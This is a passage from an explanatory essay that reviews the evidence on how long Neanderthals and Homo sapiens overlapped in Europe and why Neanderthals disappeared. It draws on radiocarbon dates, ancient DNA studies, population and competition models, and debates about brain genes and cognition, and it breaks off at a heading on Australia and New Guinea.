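Djakovic and colleagues used 66 radiocarbon dates to estimate how long Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in France and northern Spain. They dated the arrival of *Homo sapiens* by the first appearance of the Protoaurignacian, a stone-tool industry known for its small blades, which they placed between 42,650 and 42,270 years ago. They dated the end of the Neanderthals in two ways. Dated Neanderthal bones from France and Belgium give an overlap of 1,400 to 2,200 years, or 48 to 76 generations. The end of the Châtelperronian, an industry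 usually credited to Neanderthals, gives 2,400 to 2,900 years, or 82 to 98 generations.

The figure from bones is safer, because the evidence that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools is weak. That evidence consists of remains from two French sites, Saint-Césaire and the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure, and archaeologists disagree about whether the remains belong with the tools. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a layer at Arcy-sur-Cure contained both a late Neanderthal and a bone attributed to *Homo sapiens*. Both figures also assume that *Homo sapiens* made the Protoaurignacian, and the direct evidence for that is two milk teeth from Italy.

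The range of 1,400 to 2,900 years is less precise than it looks. Djakovic and colleagues also give outer limits for the arrival and the end, and put the chance of an earlier arrival or a later end at 5%. Using both limits would stretch the overlap to 6,600 years, although both are unlikely to be right at once. The overlap could also shrink, because nobody had redated the study's four French Neanderthals, now among the youngest known, using hydroxyproline, the strictest method. When laboratories used it to redate five Belgian Neanderthals, they turned out to be older than previously thought.

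Even a correct regional figure may greatly overstate how long the two populations lived side by side. The oldest Protoaurignacian dates come from the south of the study area, so *Homo sapiens* probably spread northwards. A front that moved half a kilometre a year would take 1,400 years to cover 700 kilometres, even if *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals in each valley within a single generation. At every site with both industries, the Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian, as we would expect if local replacement was this quick.

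If the region had instead been one well-mixed population, the growth formula from the first section would apply, and going from 1:100 to 100:1 in 1,400 to 2,900 years would take an advantage of 9% to 19% per generation. That is large for population growth, but it doesn't require anything as fast as a massacre.

### Why some regions had no overlap

In *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023), Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues compiled 1,544 dates and divided Europe into 16 regions. In four of them, Neanderthal industries ended before those of *Homo sapiens* began, though one of the four, the northern plateau of Spain, had no dated *Homo sapiens* industry. The table gives some of the paper's most probable dates in years ago, using only materials that show signs of human activity, such as cut bones and charcoal from hearths.

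| Region | First *Homo sapiens* industry | Last Neanderthal industry | Overlap in years | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower Danube | 45,680 | 39,540 | 6,140 | 212 |
| Mediterranean Spain | 42,630 | 36,660 | 5,970 | 206 |
| Mediterranean Italy | 44,100 | 39,720 | 4,380 | 151 |
| Upper Danube | 43,290 | 39,970 | 3,320 | 114 |
| Rhône basin | 42,970 | 40,530 | 2,440 | 84 |
| Liguria | 41,370 | 40,490 | 880 | 30 |
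| Carpathians | 42,150 | 45,930 | none (gap of 3,780) | – |
| Southern Balkans | 39,280 | 44,850 | none (gap of 5,570) | – |

These dates are often uncertain by several thousand years. The estimated overlap also depends heavily on which dates are included. With looser criteria, the overlap in the Rhône basin rises from 2,440 years to 9,490. The figure for Mediterranean Spain conflicts with the model of Higham and colleagues, in which the Mousterian ended everywhere by 39,260 years ago. If that model is right, the overlap there was at most about 3,400 years.

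The dates suggest that Neanderthals survived later where *Homo sapiens* arrived earlier, the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers had displaced them after a fixed delay. *Homo sapiens* reached the lower Danube early, yet Neanderthals survived there until late. In the nearby Carpathians, Neanderthals disappeared thousands of years before *Homo sapiens* industries appeared.

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues explain this by the food supply. They used simulated climates and a vegetation model to estimate plant growth in each region between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago, then estimated the total weight of herbivores it could support. For small herbivores (under 20 kilograms), this weight was 49% lower in regions with no overlap than in regions with overlap, and for medium-sized ones (20 to 300 kilograms) it was 41% lower. Plant growth was also 27% lower and more variable in the regions with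 no overlap. Across Europe, overlap was longer where small and medium-sized herbivores were more plentiful, whichever dates the team used. Large herbivores made no significant difference, perhaps because few predators compete for them.

The simplest reading is that both populations preferred the same places. *Homo sapiens* went first to regions with plenty of game, where Neanderthals could also survive longest, and the abundance reduced competition between them. Neanderthals may have disappeared from poorer regions during bad centuries without *Homo sapiens* playing any part. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't show what caused the disappearance.

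Sampling could also explain part of the pattern. Richer regions support more people, who leave more sites, and a larger sample of sites will usually include an earlier first date and a later last one. The overlap would then look longer in richer regions even if it wasn't. The team's statistical models allow for occupation before the oldest finds and after the youngest, which should reduce this bias, but sixteen regions with uneven records provide limited data.

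A single new site can also overturn a regional result. The study, published four months before the Ranis finds, dates the first *Homo sapiens* industries in northern central Europe, above 50° north, to about 40,000 years ago, with hardly any overlap with Neanderthals. Ranis is in that area, and using its older layer as the arrival date would give an overlap of 3,500 to 5,300 years, although the Ranis people may have disappeared well before the last local Neanderthals.

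Northern Spain may have lost its Neanderthals twice. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* finds a gap of about 4,400 years in Cantabria between the last Mousterian and the first Châtelperronian. *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* interprets a similar gap at other northern sites as a local extinction, after which different Neanderthals moved in from southwestern France. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues count both industries as Neanderthal, so their end date for Cantabria belongs to the later group. If that group did come from France, its overlap with *Homo sapiens* is not evidence of how long the original inhabitants could have survived alongside them.

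### When the two populations interbred

DNA provides a date for contact that doesn't depend on who made which tools. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues date the main interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, a range that contains Sümer and colleagues' estimate of 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. The agreement is reassuring because the first study used genomes from many periods, while the second relied mainly on people who lived soon after the interbreeding. The Neanderthals disappeared about 7,000 years, or some 240 generations, after the middle of the narrower range.

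Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared Neanderthal DNA in living people with Neanderthal genomes from Vindija in Croatia and Goyet in Belgium to find out where the interbreeding took place. That DNA was slightly closer to the Croatian genome, though the difference was significant only when they pooled the data from everyone. They conclude that most of the interbreeding probably happened outside northwestern Europe. The 7,000 years therefore run from the first lasting contact somewhere in western Eurasia to the disappearance of Neanderthals everywhere, which is longer than any local replacement took.

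People today have five large stretches of the genome with no Neanderthal DNA, probably because natural selection removed it. Sümer and colleagues found that most of these stretches were already free of it in people who lived at Ranis about 80 generations after the interbreeding.

### The first *Homo sapiens* in Europe also disappeared

The Ranis people and the woman from Zlatý kůň belonged to the earliest known branch of the population that left Africa, and Sümer and colleagues found no later people descended from them. Another team had reported a trace of this ancestry in two people who lived in Crimea 36,000 to 37,000 years ago, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce the result with better genomes. The other *Homo sapiens* from Europe whose DNA is more than 40,000 years old, from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Peștera cu Oase in Romania, contributed little or nothing to later populations.

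The Ranis group was very small, with perhaps 160 breeding adults per generation in its last 15 generations. Its members had inherited matching DNA from both parents over 5% to 7% of the genome, about as much as the Neanderthal from Vindija (7%). Three of the five immune-system genes the team checked in one Ranis man had no variation at all. So pioneering *Homo sapiens* had some of the same small-population problems as the Neanderthals, and their early presence in Europe did not guarantee success. Unlike the Neanderthals, they had a larger related population elsewhere from which more people could come.

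*Homo sapiens* reached Europe by about 47,000 years ago and lived there for several thousand years in small groups, most of which did not last. The population that lasted probably arrived with the Protoaurignacian and related industries around 43,000 to 42,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were gone 2,000 or 3,000 years later. The replacement looks more than twice as slow if it is timed from the first arrival rather than from the arrival of the population that lasted.

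### Interbreeding that shows up on only one side

Interbreeding continued in Europe. Hajdinjak, Mafessoni and colleagues (2021) reported evidence of it from Bacho Kiro in *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry*, and the man from Oase also had a close Neanderthal ancestor. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old. All contain Neanderthal DNA, and four come from people with a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back, or roughly 100 to 300 years.

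Researchers have examined nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and so far none has turned out to have a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. An ancestor ten generations back would leave stretches of *Homo sapiens* DNA averaging 10 centimorgans. In the ten genomes that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested, the longest possible stretch was 0.41 centimorgans, which is more consistent with the far older interbreeding described in the previous section.

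The absence of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors in 16 late Neanderthals suggests a real difference between the two populations. If late Neanderthals had had recent ancestors from the other population as often as early *Homo sapiens* did (4 in 13), the chance of finding none in 16 would be (9/13)¹⁶, or about 0.3%. But the 16 aren't a random sample, as this calculation assumes. Many come from a few neighbouring Belgian caves, and some may have lived before *Homo sapiens* reached the area. The absence is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.3% figure implies, and the next genome sequenced could show a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor.

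Children of mixed couples may usually have grown up among *Homo sapiens*, or interbreeding may have affected only local Neanderthal groups that left few remains. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, simulated how Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* met and mixed. Their simulations matched the decline in Neanderthal ancestry from southeastern to northwestern Europe only with strong reproductive barriers between the two populations. If that is right, the populations could have overlapped for a long time without often interbreeding successfully.

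### Two genetic studies of the last Neanderthals

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about the condition of Neanderthals before they disappeared. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, describe a population that had contracted severely and was about to collapse, while Bossoms Mesa and colleagues describe one that was well connected and showed no sign of genetic decline.

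Fotiadou and colleagues added ten mitochondrial genomes to 49 published by others. Of the 22 from late Neanderthals, 20 belonged to one branch that stretched from Spain to the Caucasus and began to diversify about 65,000 years ago (95% range 76,000 to 56,000). Earlier Neanderthals had belonged to several older branches. The team also mapped archaeological sites through time and found them most concentrated in southern France between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, during a very cold period. They infer that one group survived in southwestern France and that its descendants spread across Europe as conditions improved. They estimate that the breeding population fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago.

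Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 remains from Belgium and France, which came from at least 11 individuals according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026). They recovered nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents, from many of the remains, including a high-quality genome from Goyet. None of the individuals they could compare were close relatives. The Goyet genome lacked the long matching stretches that are common in Altai Neanderthals and appear when close relatives have children. None of three measures showed a clear increase in harmful mutations from earlier to later Neanderthals, but two came fairly close to significance (*P* of 0.08 and 0.10), so the study could have missed a modest increase.

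Comparing the dates resolves much of the apparent conflict. The contraction that Fotiadou and colleagues describe ended some 20,000 years before the Goyet individual lived. That is almost 700 generations, which is plenty of time for a small surviving group to grow into a connected population. The nuclear DNA fits this sequence, since it indicates that the ancestors of the Goyet and Vindija Neanderthals separated only about 54,000 years ago.

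A connected Neanderthal population could still have little genetic diversity by the standards of *Homo sapiens*. The Goyet individual's two sets of chromosomes differed at about 1.5 positions in every 10,000, only slightly more than the 1.2 in the inbred Altai man from the previous section and far below the 7 or 8 at Ranis. Long matching stretches reflect mating between relatives in the last few generations, while the overall number of differences reflects population size over tens of thousands of years. A population in which cousins don't mate can therefore still have low diversity because it shrank long ago.

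The studies disagree somewhat about how complete the replacement of 65,000 years ago was. Mitochondrial DNA is a single piece of DNA, so one version can replace the others by chance while much of the rest of the genome survives. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found Y chromosomes in Belgium from branches that had separated about 118,000 years ago, so several old male lines survived the contraction. A tooth from Couvin in Belgium had mitochondrial DNA from the same old branch as a Neanderthal from Mandrin. Fotiadou and colleagues had proposed that the rare old branches survived within the French refuge, but that explanation is harder to defend if one of them also occurs in Belgium. The most likely history is a large contraction and re-expansion that left a few older lineages in place. Fotiadou and colleagues say that only more nuclear genomes can show how far the replacement went.

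The late fall in population is the hardest part to check. It lasted about 2,500 years, or 86 generations. In a population with *N* breeding adults, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the remaining genetic differences each generation, so after 86 generations the share left is

(1 − 1/(2*N*))⁸⁶

This is 96% if *N* is 1,000 and 81% if *N* is 200. A loss of 4% could not be detected in a single genome, and the Goyet individual probably lived before the decline ended. Bossoms Mesa told ScienceAlert that the results "do not rule out the possibility of demographic vulnerability". Stable diversity is therefore good evidence against slow genetic decay, but it does little to show that the population wasn't shrinking, which limits its value as a warning sign.

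The evidence for the fall itself is not strong either. It comes from mitochondrial DNA alone, and this kind of analysis can make a population divided into local groups look like a shrinking one. The Belgian genomes may also not represent the rest of Europe. Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* reports that DNA is harder to recover from Spain, Portugal and Italy because it survives better in the cold. Those countries include some of the regions where Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* may have overlapped longest.

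## Neanderthals: why they disappeared

*Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals quickly enough to suggest some advantage, but not necessarily a cognitive one. Researchers have built models in which Neanderthals disappear because of a small difference in death rates, steady immigration from Africa, or chance events in small groups. The account that currently fits the evidence best is that *Homo sapiens* arrived in larger, better connected populations and occupied the land that Neanderthals needed in order to recover after cold periods. It is much less clear why those populations were larger, though a cognitive difference is one possible reason.

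### When a small advantage is enough

Ezra Zubrow published one of the first quantitative models in 1989, based on tables of how many people survive to each age. In the model, a mortality difference of about 2% eliminated the Neanderthals in roughly 30 generations. Whether a 2% difference can act that fast depends on whether it applies once per generation or every year. By the growth formula from the first section, a 2% advantage per generation changes the ratio of two populations only 1.8-fold in 30 generations. An extra 2% chance of dying every year removes about 40% of people over a 25-year generation, and if births didn't make up the loss, a population of 100,000 would be gone in 23 generations. The extra deaths could come from thinner clothing or riskier hunting as easily as from poorer planning.

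In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki asked how a small group of newcomers could displace a larger resident population. They started from the standard ecological model of competition, in which a population of *N* individuals facing *P* competitors grows at the rate

*r* × *N* × (1 − (*N* + *b* × *P*)/*K*)

Here *r* is the maximum growth rate, *K* is the number of individuals the land can support, and *b* is the effect of one competitor relative to that of one extra member of the same population. Gilpin and his co-authors let *K* rise with a population's level of culture, and let culture rise with the number of people. A population that passes a certain size can maintain better techniques, which allow it to grow further, while one below that size stays small. Newcomers with a higher level of culture can push the residents below that size even if the residents outnumber them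 at first.

The model works if *Homo sapiens* learned better than Neanderthals, or if the two were equally intelligent but *Homo sapiens* brought more accumulated knowledge. In the second case, the advantage came from whatever had happened earlier in Africa.

In 2020, Axel Timmermann made the best modelling case that *Homo sapiens* had a competitive advantage. He simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spreading, competing and interbreeding across Eurasia as temperature and plant growth changed. Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes and interbreeding had minor effects. But the model represents competitive ability as a single number, which could stand for better weapons, a wider diet or closer cooperation. Other models have since produced the extinction without a competitive advantage.

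### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assume that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were equally good at surviving. In their model, Europe has room for a limited number of bands. When one dies out, another takes its place, and chance alone determines whether the new band is Neanderthal or *Homo sapiens*. *Homo sapiens* bands keep arriving from Africa, so the species can die out in Europe any number of times and return. No Neanderthals arrive from outside, so *Homo sapiens* bands eventually replace them all.

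In a simple version of this model with 1,000 places, the descendants of one immigrant band with no advantage have a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually filling them all. A 1% advantage raises the chance to about 1 in 100, but about 99 of every 100 such bands still fail through bad luck. The disappearance of the Ranis people is therefore weak evidence either way about whether *Homo sapiens* had an advantage.

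Kolodny and Feldman present their model as a null hypothesis that researchers should reject before claiming that modern humans had an advantage over Neanderthals. They could not reject it across a wide range of model settings. This result is modest because Neanderthals disappeared only once, and a single event gives little basis for rejecting a null hypothesis.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, also simulated Neanderthal populations without immigrants. The populations ranged from 50 to 5,000 people, and the simulations covered up to 10,000 years. They included inbreeding, random fluctuations in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the extra difficulties small populations face, such as finding a mate. Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest population, but the three together could eliminate even the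 largest.

Neanderthals lasted almost 400,000 years, which is hard to explain if small populations were so fragile. That is 40 periods of 10,000 years, and with a 50% chance of dying out in each, their chance of surviving them all would have been less than one in a trillion. To have even a 5% chance of lasting that long, their risk could have been no more than about 7% per period. At that risk, it would be quite a coincidence if they died out by themselves just as *Homo sapiens* arrived.

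Vaesen could reply that the Neanderthal population had shrunk by then, as some of the genetic evidence suggests. But inbreeding was not a problem everywhere, since late Neanderthals in Belgium and France show almost no sign of mating between close relatives. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, who worked on their DNA, as saying that the population "does not seem to be dying out". According to Discover's *A Leading Theory Behind Neanderthal Extinction May Surprise You*, Vaesen has also suggested that *Homo sapiens* could have contributed to the extinction without competing with Neanderthals, by blocking the routes between their groups and so forcing more inbreeding.

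Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, argue that all such models leave out part of the explanation. Kolodny and Feldman's model has a supply of migrants because Africa supported more bands than Europe, which is a difference between environments. The small groups in Vaesen's simulations must also have had a cause. Degioanni and colleagues, in *Living on the edge* (2019), calculated that a fall of less than 4% in the fertility of young first-time mothers could have eliminated Neanderthals within 10,000 years. But fertility may have fallen because a colder climate left less food, or because *Homo sapiens* was eating it. So even a model that leaves out intelligence may start from population sizes that a difference in intelligence helped to produce.

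In 2021 Vaesen and two colleagues asked researchers to score possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 (unimportant) to 6. According to Discover, 216 responded. Currie and Meneganzin reproduce the average scores, which were 4.44 for population size, 3.19 for social advantages and 2.19 for cognitive advantages. Respondents on average considered cognition a lesser cause, but they disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.81.

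### Could interbreeding have diluted the Neanderthals?

A model of gradual dilution is easier to test, because it predicts a duration and a pattern in the DNA. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) assumes that small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities and had children there. It treats the source of immigrants as infinite, citing estimates that *Homo sapiens* outnumbered Neanderthals 10 to 100 times. According to The Debrief, the paper concludes that almost complete genetic replacement could have taken 10,000 to 30,000 years.

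If immigrants supply a fraction *m* of the ancestry of each generation, the Neanderthal share after *t* generations is (1 − *m*)ᵗ. The table gives the value of *m* that reduces this share to 1% in the time available, assuming 29-year generations.

| Period | Years | Generations | Immigrant share per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap in France and northern Spain, low estimate | 1,400 | 48 | 9.1% |
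| Overlap in France and northern Spain, high estimate | 2,900 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Minimum overlap in Europe | 5,000 | 172 | 2.6% |
| Main interbreeding to disappearance | 7,000 | 241 | 1.9% |
| Dilution model, fast | 10,000 | 345 | 1.3% |
| Dilution model, slow | 30,000 | 1,034 | 0.4% |

Even the fast version takes more than three times as long as the overlap in France and northern Spain, and longer than the 7,000 years between the main interbreeding and the Neanderthals' disappearance. The European overlap would be long enough only if the disputed tooth from Mandrin is counted, and then only for the fast version.

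More immigrants would solve the timing problem, but the explanation would still not fit the DNA evidence. Under steady dilution, the Neanderthal share falls to 10% by the halfway point, so the later members of these communities would have had mostly *Homo sapiens* ancestors. But researchers have examined nuclear DNA from 16 late Neanderthals, and none had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. No early *Homo sapiens* genome from Europe is close to an even mixture either. Heavy dilution might still have happened in southern regions where little DNA survives, but it can't be the general explanation.

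Kolodny and Feldman's model is consistent with the genetic evidence, because whole bands replace one another and interbreeding is not required. The same percentages then apply to bands. For the replacement to finish within 2,900 years, immigrant bands would have to take over about 4.5% of the places in every generation. That is possible, but it requires a lot of successful immigration from a population whose first groups in Europe mostly died out.

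### Climate and blocked recovery

A harsher climate also cannot explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by itself, since they had survived similar conditions before. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate around the time they disappeared was about as large as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. In simulations from *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, two severe cold events greatly reduced the Neanderthal population of Spain and Portugal but could eliminate it only if it was already fragile.

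Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026), in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, modelled both the changing climate and the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. As in Vidal-Cordasco's 2023 study of regional overlaps, they estimated the food supply across Europe. They used this and competition from other predators to estimate how many people each area could support. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, they did this at 1,000-year intervals from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. They then simulated Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* bands that moved, grew, shrank and died out as conditions changed.

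*Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026) reports that when the team changed only the climate, Neanderthals disappeared from some regions and retreated to the west and south, but rarely died out completely. The outcome was very different when a large *Homo sapiens* population spread into land that Neanderthals already occupied. The team ran 15,520 simulations and sorted the results with a classification tree. Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of the 12,982 runs in one branch (Anthropology.net, *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, 2026), so at least 82% of all the runs ended in extinction. That share depends on which settings the team chose to try, so it isn't an estimate of the odds that real Neanderthals faced.

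In the simulations, *Homo sapiens* prevented Neanderthals from recovering after cold periods, which killed off some bands and left the rest further apart. After earlier cold periods, the survivors' descendants could spread back into the empty land, but after later ones *Homo sapiens* might already be living there. Most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which agrees well with the radiocarbon dates.

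The team found that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* raised Neanderthals' risk of extinction even without a selective advantage. However, Rueda also reports that *Homo sapiens* reached population densities up to 25% higher than those of Neanderthals, especially in central and eastern Europe. If real *Homo sapiens* populations were denser because they ate a wider range of foods or lost fewer infants, they did have an advantage, but they may not have had one if the cause was people continuing to arrive from elsewhere. Simulations can show that a larger population would have been enough to cause the extinction, but archaeologists need other evidence to explain why it was larger.

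Contact between bands also affected survival. According to Rueda, Neanderthals died out in 16% of runs when they were highly mobile and in far more when they weren't. The 16% must come from a subset of the runs, given how many ended in extinction overall. Isolated bands were more vulnerable because they had no neighbours to provide partners or resettle a valley after a bad winter.

Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues also stress connections in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (2026), though they studied habitats and did not simulate bands. They used archaeological sites, terrain and climate to predict where Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* would have lived in cold and mild phases. ScienceAlert reports that the best Neanderthal areas were less well connected than the best *Homo sapiens* areas. Burke compares networks between groups to a safety net, since people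 could use them to share information about animal migrations or to move temporarily into someone else's territory during a crisis.

Manners's *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* reports that the study ruled out both competition and climate as the sole cause. But habitat maps are a weak test of competition. If *Homo sapiens* had driven Neanderthals out of a valley, archaeologists would find few Neanderthal sites there from that phase, and a model based on those sites could treat the valley as poor Neanderthal habitat. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) had used a similar method and found that the two populations exploited similar niches. A route between two good habitats also doesn't show that people used it. The maps are evidence that groups had an opportunity for contact, but they don't show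 whether *Homo sapiens* was better at using it.

### What Neanderthals could do

The archaeological case for a large cognitive gap has weakened considerably. A book reviewed in the Taipei Times (2012) argued that Neanderthals were reluctant to change their routines, citing their failure to copy the better spears of their *Homo sapiens* neighbours. The review also said that Neanderthals lacked symbolic objects comparable to those of *Homo sapiens*. But it assumed that the two populations lived alongside each other until 30,000 years ago, roughly 10,000 years later than current dates allow. If replacement in each valley took only a generation or two, Neanderthals had little time to copy their neighbours' spears.

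Neanderthals' hunting required planning and cooperation. In 2023 Sabine Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues described the butchered remains of more than 70 straight-tusked elephants from Neumark-Nord in Germany, where Neanderthals hunted about 125,000 years ago. Most were adult males, each of which could weigh over ten tonnes and would have fed a small band for months if the band could preserve the meat. Neanderthals also attached stone points to wooden shafts and made glue from birch bark.

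Some Neanderthal activities had no obvious practical use. MPR News' *'Kindred' dismantles simplistic views of Neanderthals* (2020) mentions pigment on shells and a geode, a hyena bone with cuts that may be an early form of notation, and rings of broken stalagmites deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France. Other researchers have dated the rings to about 176,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* could have influenced the people who built them. Currie and Meneganzin note that some Neanderthal ornaments are also older than the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe. Most archaeologists accept that Neanderthals buried some of their dead, as at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, although evidence that they placed objects in the graves is weak.

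*Homo sapiens* left far more ornaments than Neanderthals did, and later left cave paintings and carved figures. This difference is a poor measure of individual ability because it also depends on population size. If *Homo sapiens* outnumbered Neanderthals by 10 to 100 times, as Amadei and colleagues assume, archaeologists would find 10 to 100 times as many *Homo sapiens* beads from each century even if people in both populations made them at the same rate. Small populations may also lose crafts more easily, as Henrich argued for Tasmania.

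### Genes and brain shape

Fewer than 100 proteins differ between nearly all living people and the Neanderthals whose genomes researchers have sequenced. Researchers have tested whether some of these differences affect the brain. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues studied the protein TKTL1, which differs by one amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals. When they introduced the modern version into the developing brains of mice and ferrets, it increased the number of a type of stem cell that produces neurons. The Neanderthal version reduced the number of these cells in human brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The team inferred that modern humans produce more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex than Neanderthals did.

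Roberto Herai, Alysson Muotri and colleagues replied that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. If it greatly reduced the number of neurons, researchers should be able to see the effect in those people. No one has yet compared their brains with other people's, so the experiment shows only that the change can affect development, not that it made Neanderthals less intelligent.

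In a similar experiment in 2021, Muotri and Cleber Trujillo put the archaic version of another gene, NOVA1, into human organoids, which became smaller and rougher and formed different connections between neurons. Tomislav Maricic, Svante Pääbo and colleagues questioned whether the gene editing had worked as intended, because some of the cells appeared to have lost one copy of NOVA1, which could itself change how an organoid grows. In 2025 another team gave mice the modern version of the gene and found that their calls changed, though mouse calls are very different from human language.

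The gaps in living people's Neanderthal DNA are sometimes taken as further evidence that Neanderthal genes were harmful, perhaps to the brain. Infobae's *Un estudio desafía la teoría sobre el ADN neandertal* (2026) reports a study that attributes the gaps partly to which parent was Neanderthal. For example, if all the fathers were Neanderthals and all the mothers *Homo sapiens*, sons would inherit no Neanderthal X chromosome and daughters would inherit one. With equal numbers of sons and daughters, only a third of the children's X chromosomes would be Neanderthal, compared with half of their other chromosomes. Part of the shortage of Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome could therefore arise without natural selection.

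Skulls provide more direct evidence, but they preserve only the shape of the brain's outer surface. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours but longer. In 2018 Takanori Kochiyama, Naomichi Ogihara and colleagues reconstructed the brains of four Neanderthals and four early *Homo sapiens*, and concluded that the Neanderthals had a relatively smaller cerebellum. They then linked cerebellum size in living people to scores on memory and language tests. Such links are weak even among living people, so they are an unreliable guide to the abilities of a population that separated from ours more than 500,000 years ago.

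In 2019 Philipp Gunz and colleagues compared brain scans and DNA from thousands of living people. Some pieces of Neanderthal DNA were associated with slightly less rounded brains, but the effects were far too small to notice in any individual. In November 2026, Anthropology.net listed a report that a four-letter deletion in Neanderthal DNA is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. Such results may eventually show how Neanderthal brains worked, but nobody has yet connected any of them to a difference in planning or speech large enough to affect survival.

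### Individual ability or larger groups

Neanderthals held the Levant for some 20,000 years before *Homo sapiens* returned. If individual intelligence had decided the outcome, *Homo sapiens* should have won wherever the two populations met. A biological change could have reversed the result, since the brains of *Homo sapiens* were still becoming rounder during this period. Growth in population and shared knowledge could also have reversed it, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* into new African habitats from about 70,000 years ago is at least some independent evidence for that explanation.

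The distances that materials travelled also suggest that Neanderthal groups had less contact with one another than *Homo sapiens* groups did. Most Neanderthal stone tools were made from rock found within a few tens of kilometres of the site, while Upper Palaeolithic people sometimes obtained shells and stone from hundreds of kilometres away. A group with distant partners could get help in a bad year and hear about other people's inventions. This would have given *Homo sapiens* a collective cognitive advantage, even if a Neanderthal child raised in the same group would have learned just as much.

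An individual trait may have made the larger networks possible. For example, *Homo sapiens* may have been more tolerant of strangers or better at keeping track of distant relationships. Neanderthals may equally have had small networks because they lived in a colder place with less food. Researchers cannot yet distinguish between these explanations using Neanderthal DNA and skulls. Group size and contact are better supported than individual intelligence as causes of the replacement, but mostly by models and indirect evidence about how people lived.

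### Explanations and the fears of their time

Gaps in the evidence have left room for storytelling. Sahlins (2026), in *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, argues that people have used Neanderthals to think about themselves since 1856. In the traditional story, clever and well-armed *Homo sapiens* invaded Europe, slaughtered the men and raped the women. Sahlins calls this a colonial fable inherited from the late 19th century and says it survives despite the genetic findings. Nautilus' *Our Neanderthal Complex* quotes a 1933 museum guide that described the Neanderthal prefrontal area as not "fully developed" and the lobe for speech as small. According to Peeters and Zwart (2020), researchers have kept looking for some minimal difference that separates Neanderthals from us, even as the image of Neanderthals has improved.

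Recent explanations have reflected newer worries, a point that a 2026 extract from Sahlins's book makes about news reports. In 2020 a modelling study attributed the extinction of Neanderthals and two other human species to cooling, and the researchers presented the result as a warning about present-day warming, according to The Scientist's *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens’ Cousins Extinct*. Rueda's article on the 2026 simulations credits "nuestras redes sociales" (our social networks). The second species argument may also reflect a current worry, since people who fear a more intelligent rival are likely to find the old story of superior brains persuasive.

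An explanation can suit the beliefs of its time and still be true. *Homo sapiens* could have been cleverer even though colonial writers wanted to believe it, and connected groups do survive bad years better whether or not the idea is fashionable. Sahlins's critique is most useful as a reason to ask which parts of an explanation rest on evidence about Neanderthals. The dates and the earlier cold periods provide some evidence for blocked recovery, while the evidence for superior individual intelligence is still only a few disputed gene experiments and the shape of the skull.

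## Australia and New Guinea: people arrive and the giant animals vanish

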